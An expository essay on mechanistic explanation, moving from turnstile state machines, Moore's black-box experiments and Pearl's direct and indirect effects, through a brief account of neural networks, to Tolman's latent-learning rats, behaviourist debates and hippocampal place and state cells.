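# Explaining behaviour by internal mechanisms: how causes lead to responses in animals, people and machines

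## Cause, internal state and output

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by describing its parts, what they do, and how their arrangement in space and time lets them produce that behaviour together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes asking for a mechanism as asking for at least some of the details between a cause and its effect. For example, a tap below the kneecap can cause a kick, and a question typed to a language model (a computer program that produces text) can cause a printed answer. In both cases, an observer can easily record the input and output, but most of what happens in between is hidden.

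In the seventeenth century, "mechanism" roughly meant the programme of Descartes and Boyle, which explained all change as bits of matter moving and pushing on one another. The current version is much looser. Its mechanisms may involve chance, run in loops or spread over a whole organ, and they need not involve pushing or pulling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), this version came out of programmes in the history and philosophy of science at Chicago and Pittsburgh in the 1970s. People there had looked closely at how biologists work, and they doubted the then-standard view that to explain an event is to derive it from a law of nature.

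### A turnstile and its state

A coin-operated turnstile is about the simplest system whose behaviour has to be explained partly by its internal state. When someone pushes the arm, it sometimes turns and sometimes stays put, even if the push is exactly the same. It turns only if someone has paid since the last person went through. An explanation of what the arm does therefore has to include whether the turnstile is locked or unlocked at that moment, as well as the push.

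| State before | Input | Output | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | push | arm stays put | locked |
| locked | coin | none | unlocked |
| unlocked | push | arm turns | locked |
| unlocked | coin | none (the coin is wasted) | unlocked |

The table contains two functions. One takes the present state and the present input and gives the output. The other takes the same two things and gives the next state:

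output now = *g*(state now, input now)

next state = *f*(state now, input now)

Engineers call anything that fits this description a finite-state machine if it has a limited number of states. If chance plays a role, *f* and *g* give probabilities instead of definite values, and the rest of the description stays the same.

The second function gives the machine a memory, though a very selective one. Suppose one turnstile has just taken a single coin, another has taken two coins in a row, and a third has taken a coin, let someone through and taken another coin. All three are now unlocked and will respond alike to any further sequence of coins and pushes, so anyone who knows the current state can predict their responses without knowing the history. In this fairly exact sense, a state is what remains of the past. It preserves only the differences between histories that affect what the system will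 do. A turnstile that credited the passenger with every coin would need more states, one for each number of unspent coins.

In a real turnstile, such a state is simply the position of a bolt. An observer can infer the state without seeing the bolt, because it would explain the pattern of inputs and outputs. Behaviourist psychologists objected when others made the same kind of inference about animals, since a full record of past inputs would seem to explain the behaviour equally well.

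### Different insides, same behaviour

In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. He asked how much an experimenter can learn about such a machine by feeding it inputs and noting its outputs, without opening it.

A second turnstile could have a wheel with four positions, labelled locked A, unlocked A, locked B and unlocked B, instead of a bolt with two. A coin moves the wheel from locked A to unlocked A, the next push moves it to locked B, the next coin to unlocked B, and the next push back to locked A. No experiment with coins and pushes could distinguish this turnstile from the first, because the A and B positions respond identically to every possible sequence. Moore showed how to merge such equivalent states to find the smallest machine with the same behaviour, which is the most that experiments from outside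 can reveal. Finding out whether the real turnstile has two positions or four requires opening it.

Moore also showed that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would have produced the same record but would behave differently later. A turnstile that jams after 10,000 passengers has the same record, up to that point, as one that never jams. If an experimenter already knows an upper limit on the machine's number of states, and knows that it can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment will let her predict all its later behaviour. But that limit is a claim about the inside of the machine, and she must have learned it from something other than the inputs and outputs.

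Testing can also destroy the information the tester wants. Moore described a four-state machine in which any two states can be distinguished by some experiment, but no single experiment can always identify the starting state. Any input that helps distinguish one pair of states also changes the machine's state, which destroys information needed to distinguish another pair.

John Wentworth's 2019 essay *Gears vs Behavior* makes the point about different insides with a gearbox. On one side is a crank, on the other a wheel. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of measurements, and the winning statistical model is superbly accurate. It is a black-box model, one that predicts outputs from inputs and has no content about what lies between them. Now consider two gearboxes, one with three gears and one with five, that turn the wheel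 in just the same way. The winning model fits both equally well. (Behaviour does rule some things out. In a plain row of meshed gears each one turns the opposite way from its neighbour, so a four-gear box would spin the wheel backwards. It is three and five that no amount of cranking will separate.)

Wentworth argues that the mechanism matters even when a statistical model predicts well, because the predictions are good only for the conditions in which someone collected the data. Suppose all the measurements come from people turning the crank by hand, and then someone attaches a motor. The inputs are now far outside the range of the data, but a person who has seen the gears can work out what will happen. Or suppose a switch on top of the box disconnects the gears, and nobody has ever thrown it. No record of past behaviour shows what the switch does, but a look inside shows it at once. I think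 Wentworth is a little too confident about the motor, since at high enough speed the teeth will strip, and a drawing of the gears that omits the strength of the metal won't predict that.

The general point survives that: knowledge of the inside carries over to unfamiliar inputs and altered parts, as far as the knowledge goes.

In nearly a century of data, unemployment was low when inflation was high, a relationship that economists call the Phillips curve. The pattern broke down in the 1970s, when several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. It had depended partly on people's expectations, and these changed as people came to expect the inflation and acted accordingly. A central bank therefore could not use permanent inflation to keep unemployment permanently low. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted the breakdown from models of what individual people expect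 and decide.

Behaviour can still be good evidence about internal mechanisms when the investigator combines it with other knowledge. If the wheel's motion depends only on how the crank is turning now, the box probably has no sizeable flywheel coupled to the wheel. Wentworth's other example is a pair of dice that the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled 20,000 times in the nineteenth century. In 1979, the physicist E. T. Jaynes started from two facts about how people make dice. The last cut is the hardest to get even, and the hollowed pips remove a little weight. From the frequencies he then inferred that the white die was slightly short along the axis between its 3 and its 4. Measuring the die with calipers could refute this inference, however well it fits the rolls.

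### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

Three definitions have shaped the discussion of mechanisms. Stuart Glennan (1996) defines a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through "the interaction of a number of parts according to direct causal laws". *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up conditions to finishing conditions. *Explanation* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2005) defines a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" by virtue of its component parts, their operations and their organisation.

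These accounts overlap a good deal, and any of them would apply to the turnstile. The coin presses a lever, the lever draws back the bolt, the push turns the arm, and the turning arm lets the bolt spring back into place. The accounts disagree about what connects the steps in such an explanation.

Machamer and colleagues object to Glennan's reliance on laws because they find few laws in the sciences they know best. Physiologists can use Ohm's law for parts of what happens when nerve cells signal to one another, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, and biologists often use that binding to explain things. In place of laws, Machamer and colleagues put activities such as binding, opening and pumping, which they regard as just as basic as the things that engage in them. Penicillin clears up pneumonia through what it does, and its presence alone explains nothing. In a diagram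 of a mechanism such as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name the activity. Glennan later gave up the word "law". His 2002 version requires only generalisations about how a change in one part brings about a change in another, provided they stay true when someone actually makes the change.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the term "operations" to draw attention to the parts involved as well as their activity. An enzyme, for example, operates on a substance and changes it. They also worry that a definition with a start and a finish will lead people to look for linear sequences. A heart has no finishing condition, because it continually responds to the circulation and the circulation responds to it.

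They also point out that people do the explaining, using models of the mechanism, which may be sentences, diagrams, equations or simulations. Hearts pumped blood long before anyone understood them, but the pumping was not an explanation. An explanation based on a wrong model is still mechanistic, though false, as when someone describes the five-gear box as having three gears.

Glennan and others have since settled on a minimal definition: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition is widely accepted. It doesn't require a mechanism to work more than once or to serve a purpose. It does exclude some things that people offer as explanations, such as a correlation, a mere sequence of events, or a spatial arrangement in which nothing happens,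 though critics say it hardly excludes anything. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, has organised parts but isn't a mechanism, because nothing happens in it. Since the definition ties every mechanism to a phenomenon, which parts of a turnstile count depends on whether the question is how it admits passengers or why it squeaks.

### Prediction, history and constitution

A good prediction can fail as an explanation. If a flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, we can calculate that the pole is ten metres high, but the shadow is not the cause of that height. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it. In both cases, we can derive the fact from true premises and a dependable regularity, which was all that the older, law-based theory of explanation required. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that explanation is more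 closely tied to causes than to the ability to predict.

A related failure is to redescribe something instead of explaining it. The gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, applies to every balloon that expands when heated. But it does not explain why gases behave this way, because it is only a general statement that they do. Critics traditionally mocked such answers by saying that a drug produces its effect because it has a special power to produce that effect.

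People who ask for a cause may want either a historical explanation (philosophers say "etiological"), which describes what led up to the phenomenon, or a constitutive one, which describes the parts whose activities make it up. The philosopher Wesley Salmon drew this distinction in 1984, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an expanding balloon. The historical explanation is that the air in the balloon became warmer. The constitutive explanation is that the warmer molecules move faster and together strike the rubber with greater force. The two are easier to tell apart for human memory. A historical explanation describes how children become able to recall episodes from their lives, through factors such as the growth of certain brain regions and conversations with parents. A constitutive explanation describes how the working parts of a brain that already has this ability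 store an episode.

The two kinds of answer don't compete, and a person can have either without the other. A mechanic may know exactly how a turnstile works without knowing who designed it or why, while a historian of the subway may know who designed it and why but not how it works. The gas law is therefore sometimes useful. "It got hotter, and gases expand when they get hotter" is a decent historical explanation of why a particular balloon grew this afternoon, and it fails only when someone wants to know what goes on inside the gas.

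### Interventions

The most influential account of what separates the barometer from a real cause of the storm is James Woodward's, set out at length in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, one thing causes another if there is some way of changing the second by intervening on the first. Forcing the barometer's needle down would not change the weather, but lowering the air pressure over a whole region, if that were possible, would.

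Woodward's account depends on a careful definition of an intervention. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the lever inside the turnstile moves the bolt, and she presses the lever down with a screwdriver. To count as an intervention, the screwdriver must fix the lever's position, overriding the coin that would normally do so. Any effect the screwdriver has on the bolt must come through the lever. If the handle also knocks the bolt, the test can't show whether the lever moves it. Her decision to press must also be uncorrelated with other causes of the bolt's moving, which it would not be if she pressed only when a colleague had just turned the maintenance key. A randomised drug trial is designed to meet the same conditions by using a coin toss to decide who gets the drug.

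Woodward's account of mechanisms also requires what philosophers call modularity, which means that one relation between parts can be changed without disturbing the others. Turnstiles are mostly modular; if someone saws off the lever, the spring on the bolt still works. Modularity is less reliable in living things, because other cells may take over some of the work after an injury, and the experimenter is then studying a different system from the one she started with. The minimal definition leaves out modularity partly to include systems whose parts are only more or less separable.

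Defenders of activities object that this account concerns what would happen under changes nobody has made, whereas a mechanism consists of what does happen. The reply is that a list of activities, however vivid, provides no way to test which ones are relevant. The turnstile's lever clicks as it draws back the bolt, and clicking is an activity too, but the bolt still moves when someone muffles the click, so the click does not help move it. This reply seems strong enough for experimental purposes, and philosophers have used the same idea to develop tests for whether a part belongs to a mechanism or is merely located inside it.

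### Total, direct and indirect effects

A cause often acts partly through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, and partly in other ways. For example, a drug may cure patients but also give them headaches, for which they take aspirin, which has effects of its own. We can then ask how much of the drug's benefit comes through the aspirin. The computer scientist Judea Pearl put this question in general form in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally 2001), which defines the relevant quantities for systems of any kind, including those in which effects do not simply add.

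A made-up case with round numbers shows how the definitions work. A system either responds or doesn't. The probability that it responds depends on whether a certain cause is present and whether a certain mediator is on:

| | Mediator off | Mediator on |
|---|---|---|
| Cause absent | 10% | 60% |
| Cause present | 20% | 90% |

Suppose also that the cause always switches the mediator on, and that the mediator stays off without it. Let *Y*(*x*, *m*) be the probability of a response when the cause is set to *x* and the mediator to *m*, where 1 means present or on and 0 means absent or off. Let *M*(*x*) be the value the mediator takes when the cause is set to *x* and the mediator is not set directly. In this system, *M*(0) = 0 and *M*(1) = 1.

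The total effect compares the system with the cause and without it, and lets the mediator follow along:

total effect = *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)) = 90 − 10 = 80 points

For the natural direct effect, one introduces the cause but keeps the mediator as it would have been without the cause:

natural direct effect = *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)) = 20 − 10 = 10 points

The natural indirect effect reverses this. One withholds the cause and puts the mediator into the condition that the cause would have given it:

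natural indirect effect = *Y*(0, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)) = 60 − 10 = 50 points

The two routes account for 10 and 50 of the 80 points, leaving 20 that neither route produces alone. The cause adds 10 points when the mediator is off and 30 when it is on. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the extra 20 points appear only when both the cause and the mediator are present. The formula in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, which follows work by Tyler VanderWeele, gives the same figure: 90 − 60 − 20 + 10 = 20.

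Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in linear systems, where each influence contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. In nonlinear systems they may not, and both can even be zero while the total effect is large. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks the disease jointly with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein helps without the other, so the whole benefit comes from their interaction.

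Because of the leftover points, an experiment's estimate of how much a mediator matters depends on the starting condition. Switching on the mediator alone in a resting system raises the response from 10% to 60%, a gain of 50 points. Silencing the mediator while the cause is present lowers the response from 90% to 20%, a loss of 70 points. Both measurements are sound, and they differ by the 20 points of interaction. Pearl's theorem relating the effects of a change to those of the reverse change explains the difference. The total effect of 80 points is the direct effect of adding the cause, 10, plus the 70 points lost through the indirect route when the cause is removed. A claim that a mediator "carries" some percentage of an effect should therefore state the baseline, because both 50/80 and 70/80 are defensible in this example.

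The indirect effect and the interaction also depend on how reliably the cause switches on the mediator. If it did so only half the time, at random, the direct effect would still be 10 points, but the indirect effect would fall to 25, the interaction to 10 and the total to 45.

A direct effect is "natural" when the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the treatment. If the experimenter instead fixes the mediator at a chosen value, the result is what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. In the table, the controlled direct effect is 10 points with the mediator off and 30 with it on. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only alongside aspirin. Her natural direct effect is zero because she would take no aspirin without the treatment, but the treatment would have an effect if she were given aspirin regardless.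 Which effect to measure depends on the question. For example, a court is asking about a natural direct effect when it asks whether an employer would have hired the same applicant, with the same qualifications, had she been a man.

Pearl credits James Robins and Sander Greenland with identifying a problem with the natural direct effect. To find it in a particular patient, one must treat her while holding her aspirin at the level she would have chosen untreated, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same moment. Randomising the treatment does not solve this. One can estimate the average effect over a population, but only by assuming that, after allowing for measured background factors, whatever makes people inclined to take aspirin is unrelated to how they would respond at given levels of drug and aspirin. This assumption is often doubtful. The definitions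 have nonetheless become standard. *Causal mediation analysis*, an introduction from 2025, explains them in much the same terms, and *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) takes them as the starting point for newer variants.

### Two senses of "sufficient"

People who discuss mechanisms use "sufficient" in two senses, and confusing them causes a lot of needless argument. Conditions are sufficient to produce an output when the output follows once they are in place. An account is sufficient to answer a question when a person who understands it learns what the questioner wanted to know.

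A sufficient cause usually includes more conditions than people remember. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that yeast cells ferment only when glucose and ADP (a molecule cells use to store energy) are available and oxygen is not, so the chemical machinery inside the cell is not enough by itself. When neuroscientists report that activating one group of cells is sufficient for a movement, they mean in an animal that is otherwise intact and awake. In the numerical example, the mediator alone produces a response 60% of the time, so it has a large effect but is not strictly sufficient.

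Whether an explanation is adequate depends on the question it answers. If someone asks why a turnstile's arm turned for one passenger and not for the man before her, it is a full answer to say that she paid and he didn't, even though the arm also needs a push, a working spring and many other things to turn. The same answer is useless if the question is how a coin frees the arm. A list of the position and velocity of every atom in the turnstile at the moment of the push would describe conditions sufficient for the arm to turn, but it would give hardly anyone an answer to their question about turnstiles.

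Whether an account is sufficient therefore depends on the question, but it is not a matter of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists correctness among the norms for constitutive explanations, which means that the account must describe how the mechanism actually works, not just how it might have worked. The three-gear story is false of a five-gear box even if it satisfies everyone who hears it. A constitutive explanation must also include some information about the mechanism's internal workings, though not all of it. How much is enough remains in dispute, and the equations for the nerve impulse are a favourite test case.

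### Nerve cells and artificial networks

The inside of a resting nerve cell, or neuron, is roughly 70 thousandths of a volt negative relative to the fluid outside. Signals from other cells raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the cell's membrane open, sodium ions flow in, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within a millisecond or two. Neuroscientists call this firing. A given cell's pulses are all about the same size, so the differences are mainly in whether, when and how often it fires. The pulse travels along a fibre, the axon, to junctions with other cells, called synapses. In the textbook mechanism that Machamer and colleagues use as their example, the first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and depolarise it, bringing its voltage closer to the threshold. Other synapses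 make firing less likely. The strength of a synapse can change with use, and neuroscientists regard such changes as a principal basis of learning. A nervous system thus has a state that changes from one millisecond to the next, in its voltages and firing, and another that can last for years, in the strengths of its connections.

An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely based on this picture. Its units are numbers, each typically computed by multiplying the numbers in an earlier layer by a set of weights, adding up the results and passing the sum through a simple function. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations, the numbers that the network computes along the way, change with each input. A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens of a text into lists of numbers, processes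 them through many layers, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the growing text carries information from step to step, much as the bolt does in the turnstile. The weights come from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually follow in a very large body of text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished network on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, usually to change how it behaves. How a model got its weights is a historical question, and how those weights and the activations produce a particular answer is a constitutive one. To study the constitutive question, researchers can run the same network twice on the same text and copy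 an activation from one run into another, which lets them measure the natural direct effect in a single case, as no clinician can with a patient.

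## Rats in a maze: inferring a state from behaviour

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, psychologists at Berkeley, reported an experiment in which hungry rats spent seventeen days running a maze with fourteen choice points. At each choice point one way led onward and the other into a blind alley, and the experimenters counted the wrong turns. An always-fed group found food at the end of every run, and a never-fed group found none there. A late-fed group found none for the first ten days and found food on every run after that.

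The always-fed rats made steadily fewer errors. The never-fed rats improved only a little, and so did the late-fed rats while their goal box was empty. The graph in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows that the late-fed rats' errors dropped sharply on day 12, the first run after they had found food. According to Ormrod (2008), they then did slightly better than the always-fed rats.

It is hard to see how one meal after one run could have taught the late-fed rats a whole series of correct turns that the always-fed group had needed many days to learn. More likely, they had learned much of the layout during their ten days of wandering but had lacked a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning. Before day 12, the rats were in a state that would affect their behaviour once they had been fed, but their error scores gave almost no sign of it.

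### Hull's habits

In the leading theory of learning in the 1940s, Clark Hull of Yale held that animals acquire connections between stimuli and responses. If a hungry rat hears a tone, presses a lever and gets food, its hunger falls, and the fall in hunger strengthens the connection between the tone and the press. On this theory, a rat learns a route through a maze as a series of habits, with the sight and feel of each choice point setting off a turn, and doesn't need to know the layout. Hull distrusted words like "purpose" and "expectation". *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) recounts that he advised theorists to think of an animal as a self-maintaining robot, made of materials as unlike human beings as possible.

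Hull also wrote equations. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, examine the one for the strength of a habit:

habit strength = *M* × (1 − e^(−*kw*)) × e^(−*jt*) × e^(−*ut′*) × (1 − e^(−*iN*))

Here *w* is the amount of reward, *t* the delay before it arrives, *t′* the time between signal and response, and *N* the number of rewarded trials. *M* is a maximum, and the other letters are constants that the experimenter fits to the data. The last bracket rises from 0 towards 1 as *N* increases, quickly at first and then more slowly. If *i* were 0.2, for example, a habit would reach 18% of its ceiling after one rewarded trial and 86% after ten.

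The late-fed rats seem to contradict this equation. With no reward, *w* and *N* are both zero, so after ten days the rats should have had no habits, and a single meal should have produced only weak ones. A larger *i* would make one meal strengthen habits more, but then the always-fed rats should have learned the maze almost immediately.

Hull's followers could reply that the reward was never zero. The never-fed rats did improve somewhat, and *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory for events, attributes this to the small reward of getting out of the maze. In the last version of his theory, in 1952, Hull made habit depend only on the number of rewarded trials and moved the amount of reward into a separate incentive factor, which multiplies habit. A rat could then build up good habits on tiny rewards but barely show them, because the incentive was so small. Food would sharply increase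 the incentive, and performance would improve just as sharply.

This is a respectable answer. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and counted it as an error to teach that behavioural theories could not account for latent learning. However, in a review of research on reward from the 1940s, Leo Postman pointed to the "vexing possibility" that what an experimenter regards as mere information may act as a reward. A theorist who is free to find a small reward behind every instance of learning can never be proved wrong, so the answer is useful only if the theorist says in advance how large the hidden reward is and what it will do.

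Tolman made a more basic objection in his autobiography, which Ritchie (1964) reprints in *Edward Chace Tolman*. He complained that in theories like Hull's, a reward works as if someone had shot pleasantness at the animal from a squirt gun. He could not see how a reduction in hunger could act backwards on the right connections in the brain merely because they were the last ones used.

### Skinner's objection

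B. F. Skinner thought that both men were looking in the wrong place. He accepted that animals have insides. His argument, which he set out in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), was that a science of behaviour gains nothing by referring to inner states. An experimenter withholds water, the rat becomes thirsty, and the rat drinks. If the deprivation fixes the thirst and the thirst fixes the drinking, then the deprivation fixes the drinking:

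state = *F*(history)

output = *g*(state, input) = *g*(*F*(history), input) = *h*(history, input)

The function *h* contains no inner state, yet it gives the same predictions as the longer version. If deprivation alone does not determine the thirst, something else must help determine it, and the investigator should find out what. Talking about thirst only delays that search. Skinner added that, in practice, the experimenter can withhold water but cannot adjust the thirst directly.

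Latent learning is compatible with this position. A rat runs the maze well after ten days of wandering followed by a meal, and a complete record of such histories would include that fact. Jensen's list of textbook errors also includes describing Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought learning impossible without reinforcement.

The logic is valid, so a reply has to show what an explanation loses when it leaves out the internal state. Neal Miller, a student of Hull's, gave one in 1959. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. She can measure the result by how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, or how much bitter quinine she must add to the water before it stops drinking. If she leaves thirst out of her explanation, she needs nine laws, one linking each treatment to each measure.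 Including thirst reduces the number to six, with three laws linking the treatments to thirst and three linking thirst to the measures.

Assuming a shared state also leads to a prediction that does not follow from nine unconnected laws. If a day without water and a certain dose of salt make rats drink equally, they should also make them press equally fast and tolerate equally bitter water. If they don't, thirst is not a single state. MacCorquodale and Meehl make the same point about electric current, which we can measure by the silver it deposits or by the deflection of a needle. The two measurements agree as a matter of fact, not by definition. Hull's theory could be proved wrong in a similar way, because he made the speed of a response, its probability and its resistance to extinction (how long it persists once rewards stop) all depend on one quantity, so the three must rise and fall together.

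Skinner could still state that agreement as another law about what an observer can record. The philosopher Carl Hempel took up this more general problem.

### The theoretician's dilemma

Hempel's 1958 essay *The Theoretician's Dilemma* starts from an argument, applicable to every science, that scientists can do without a theory's terms for unobserved things. If the terms establish connections between observations, a law that connects the observations directly can replace them. If they don't establish such connections, they are useless.

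A theorem by the logician William Craig gives the argument formal support. Craig showed that, for any theory whose axioms a machine could list, we can construct a second theory that uses only observational words and has exactly the same observational consequences. The second theory can therefore leave out inner states, electrons and genes without losing any deduction about what anyone will observe.

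Hempel accepted the theorem but denied that theories serve only to deduce observations from other observations. Craig's replacement usually has infinitely many axioms, and one needs the original theory to construct it, so nobody could work with it. It also loses some reasonable inferences. In Hempel's example, a theory says that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30°C, and "white phosphorus" is its only theoretical term. Because other substances may smell of garlic or burn the skin, nobody can deduce any of these properties from the rest, so Craig's replacement is empty. But a chemist who notices the smell, the burns and the solubility will conclude that the substance is probably white phosphorus, and will keep it cool so that it doesn't catch fire.

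The inference from the maze has the same form. An investigator who sees the errors drop on day 12 concludes that the rats had probably already learned the layout. She expects them to find another route if she blocks a familiar path, although she has observed no law connecting sudden drops in errors with blocked paths.

### Dormitive virtue

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to lull the senses. Latent learning can easily become the same kind of circular explanation if we say that the rats' errors fell because they had learned the maze, when our only evidence that they had learned it is that their errors fell.

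The candidate's answer is slightly better than its reputation. It places the cause in the opium rather than in the warm bed or the doctor's soothing manner, and a test with an opium-free pill could prove that wrong. But nothing further follows from it. A better answer would have consequences beyond the sleep it was meant to explain, and would describe the virtue in a way that could turn out to be false. Chemists and physiologists eventually supplied both. Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century, and in the 1970s researchers found the receptors in the brain to which it binds. That account correctly predicts that a drug that blocks those receptors will wake someone who has taken too much.

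In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish tested another consequence of the same sort. They trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and opened a fan of new ones. A rat that had learned where the food was should take the path pointing towards it, whereas one that had learned only a series of turns would have no basis for choosing. More than a third of the rats took the path towards the food, far more than chose any other. The prediction was a good test because it was risky, but the result has not held up well. The rats could have steered by a lamp near the goal, and Kim, in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, notes that several later studies failed to replicate the finding.

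### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

Psychologists in the 1940s used "intervening variable" for almost anything they placed between stimulus and response. MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed keeping the term for quantities that only summarise data. They contrasted the electrical resistance of a wire with an electron. The resistance summarises how much current a given voltage will produce. An electron is supposed to be a thing, and statements about it go beyond the measurements that support them.

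Hull's equation shows how little one asserts by summarising data. One could call its last bracket "cumulative reinforcement" and treat that as a variable. If a critic asks whether cumulative reinforcement really exists, the only answer is that the equation fits the data. One could also multiply out the brackets and group the terms differently. MacCorquodale and Meehl count fifteen equivalent sets of intervening variables that one could define this way, and only convenience favours one set over another.

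MacCorquodale and Meehl call the other kind of concept a hypothetical construct. For example, a physicist can assume that a gas consists of small particles in motion, add some simplifications, and derive the law that pressure times volume is constant at a given temperature, but she cannot derive the particles from the law. The particles have what MacCorquodale and Meehl, following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, call surplus meaning, so the particle theory could be false even if the gas law held perfectly. Habit strength becomes a hypothetical construct as soon as someone takes it to be a change in the nervous system and not just a product of four functions.

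Skinner only summarised behaviour, so no discovery about the brain could count for or against what he said. Hypothetical constructs must meet a stricter standard: what they posit has to be compatible with the findings of neighbouring sciences. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example of a construct that fails this standard is Freud's libido. The term may start as a general name for sexual needs, but it soon comes to mean something that flows, gets dammed up and returns to earlier channels, and the nervous system has no pipes that could carry such a fluid. They allow that the fluid could be only a metaphor, and that some undiscovered process might have the right formal properties, but they think this unlikely.

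This distinction also makes the charge of dormitive virtue more precise. A summary of a single law does not explain that law, but a summary that ties several laws together, as thirst does, is a claim that could be false, although it is only a claim about observations. Learning what is happening inside the animal requires a construct with surplus meaning and a way to test whether that additional meaning is correct.

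### What Tolman meant by a map

Tolman had introduced the term "intervening variable" and defined such variables as a way to break one very complicated function into manageable parts, which makes them summaries. But in his 1948 article *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* he wrote that, as a rat learns, "something like a field map of the environment" becomes established in its brain. Taken literally, this map is a hypothetical construct, because Tolman was claiming that it exists and roughly where it is.

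Scholars disagree about how literally to take Tolman. Amundson (1983) argues in *E. C. Tolman and the Intervening Variable* that Tolman was a realist about what went on inside his rats, and that both behaviourists and their opponents misread his intervening variables. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that the map was a metaphor, like the diagrams of forces and paths that Tolman had drawn for years. Delmore points out that Tolman hardly mentioned maps again in the remaining twelve years of his career and continued to describe his models as aids to thinking. *Ambivalent Tolman* (2026) attributes the disagreement partly to Tolman's prose, which supports both readings.

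Delmore's evidence suggests that Tolman did not firmly believe in maps inside the head. But his sentence about the rat's brain is either true or false regardless of what he meant by it, and later researchers were able to investigate it.

### Place cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fired mainly when a freely moving rat was in one part of its surroundings. Different cells fired in different parts, so an observer who records from enough of these place cells can work out where the animal is. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in 1978 that the hippocampus contains a cognitive map. They distinguished their idea from Tolman's because they did not think he meant his map to exist in the brain.

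According to Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, researchers then spent some twenty years trying to explain nearly all the firing of these cells by position, although O'Keefe and Dostrovsky had noticed other influences. The same cells can fire differently in the same place when the task changes. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (2025) reports cells whose activity follows the animal's position relative to a reward, so if these cells do form a map, it represents more than physical location.

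Some of the activity is still much like a map. Grid cells, in a region next to the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced points across a space. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (2025) reports that the position decoded from these cells repeatedly sweeps ahead of the animal, alternating between left and right, and extends beyond the walls of the box into places the animal has never been. A set of habits, each linking a familiar sight to a turn, includes nothing that corresponds to those places.

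### A state forming over days

Unlike position, the late-fed rats' state could not be seen from outside. A more recent experiment comes closer to recording a state of that kind. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, trained eleven mice to run on a floating ball in front of screens that showed a corridor. On each run, water was available at either a near or a far spot, and a pattern on the wall early in the corridor indicated which. Everything else looked the same on both kinds of run. When a mouse passed the plain grey wall just before the near spot, it could not see any sign of whether to lick, so it had to retain the information from the earlier pattern.

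The researchers followed about 4,000 hippocampal cells in each mouse throughout learning. At each point in the corridor, they measured the correlation between the pattern of activity across all the cells on near runs and the pattern on far runs. A correlation close to 1 means the two patterns are nearly the same, and a correlation close to zero, which the paper calls orthogonal, means they have almost nothing in common.

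At first the patterns depended largely on what the mouse could see, and many cells responded similarly to several of the grey stretches. By the third session the different grey stretches within a corridor had separate patterns. Later the near-run and far-run patterns also became different from each other, usually first in the part of the corridor before the far spot and then in the part before the near spot. Over the same days the mice went from licking everywhere to licking only where the water would be.

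In most mice, the patterns for the beginning and end of the corridor stayed similar across both kinds of run. This is expected of a state, because the wall pattern no longer affects what happens once a mouse has had its water, and at the start of the next run the mouse has not yet seen a new one.

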